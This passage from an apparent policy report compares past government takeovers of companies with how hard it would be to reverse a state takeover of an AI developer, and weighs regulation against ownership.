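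### Undoing a takeover

A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and President Biden's order on AI safety tests lasted less than fifteen months. Government control of companies has usually lasted longer.

| Takeover | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | December 1917 | March 1920, when Congress returned them to their owners |
| Steel mills | April 1952 | June 1952, after the Supreme Court's ruling |
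| Conrail, formed from bankrupt railways | 1976 | 1987, when the government sold its shares to the public |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | September 2008 | Had not ended by the close of 2025, although officials had called it temporary |
| General Motors | 2009 | 2013, when the government sold its last shares |

The government was able to return or sell these companies because most of what they owned kept its value. A railway is still useful after two years of poor management. An AI developer that fell behind for a year under state control would have outdated models and probably fewer of its best researchers. The government might also have classified much of the developer's work by then. Selling the company would be legally simple but might not restore anything like the developer the government had taken over.

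This favours trying rules first when officials are unsure how dangerous AI is, because moving from rules to ownership is easier than moving back. But rules that are easy to repeal give weaker protection, since a developer that dislikes one can wait for the next president. Waiting can also make a takeover more expensive. Anthropic's value rose from about $960 billion in May 2026 to $1.75 trillion in November, so putting off a purchase for those six months would have added nearly $800 billion to the price.
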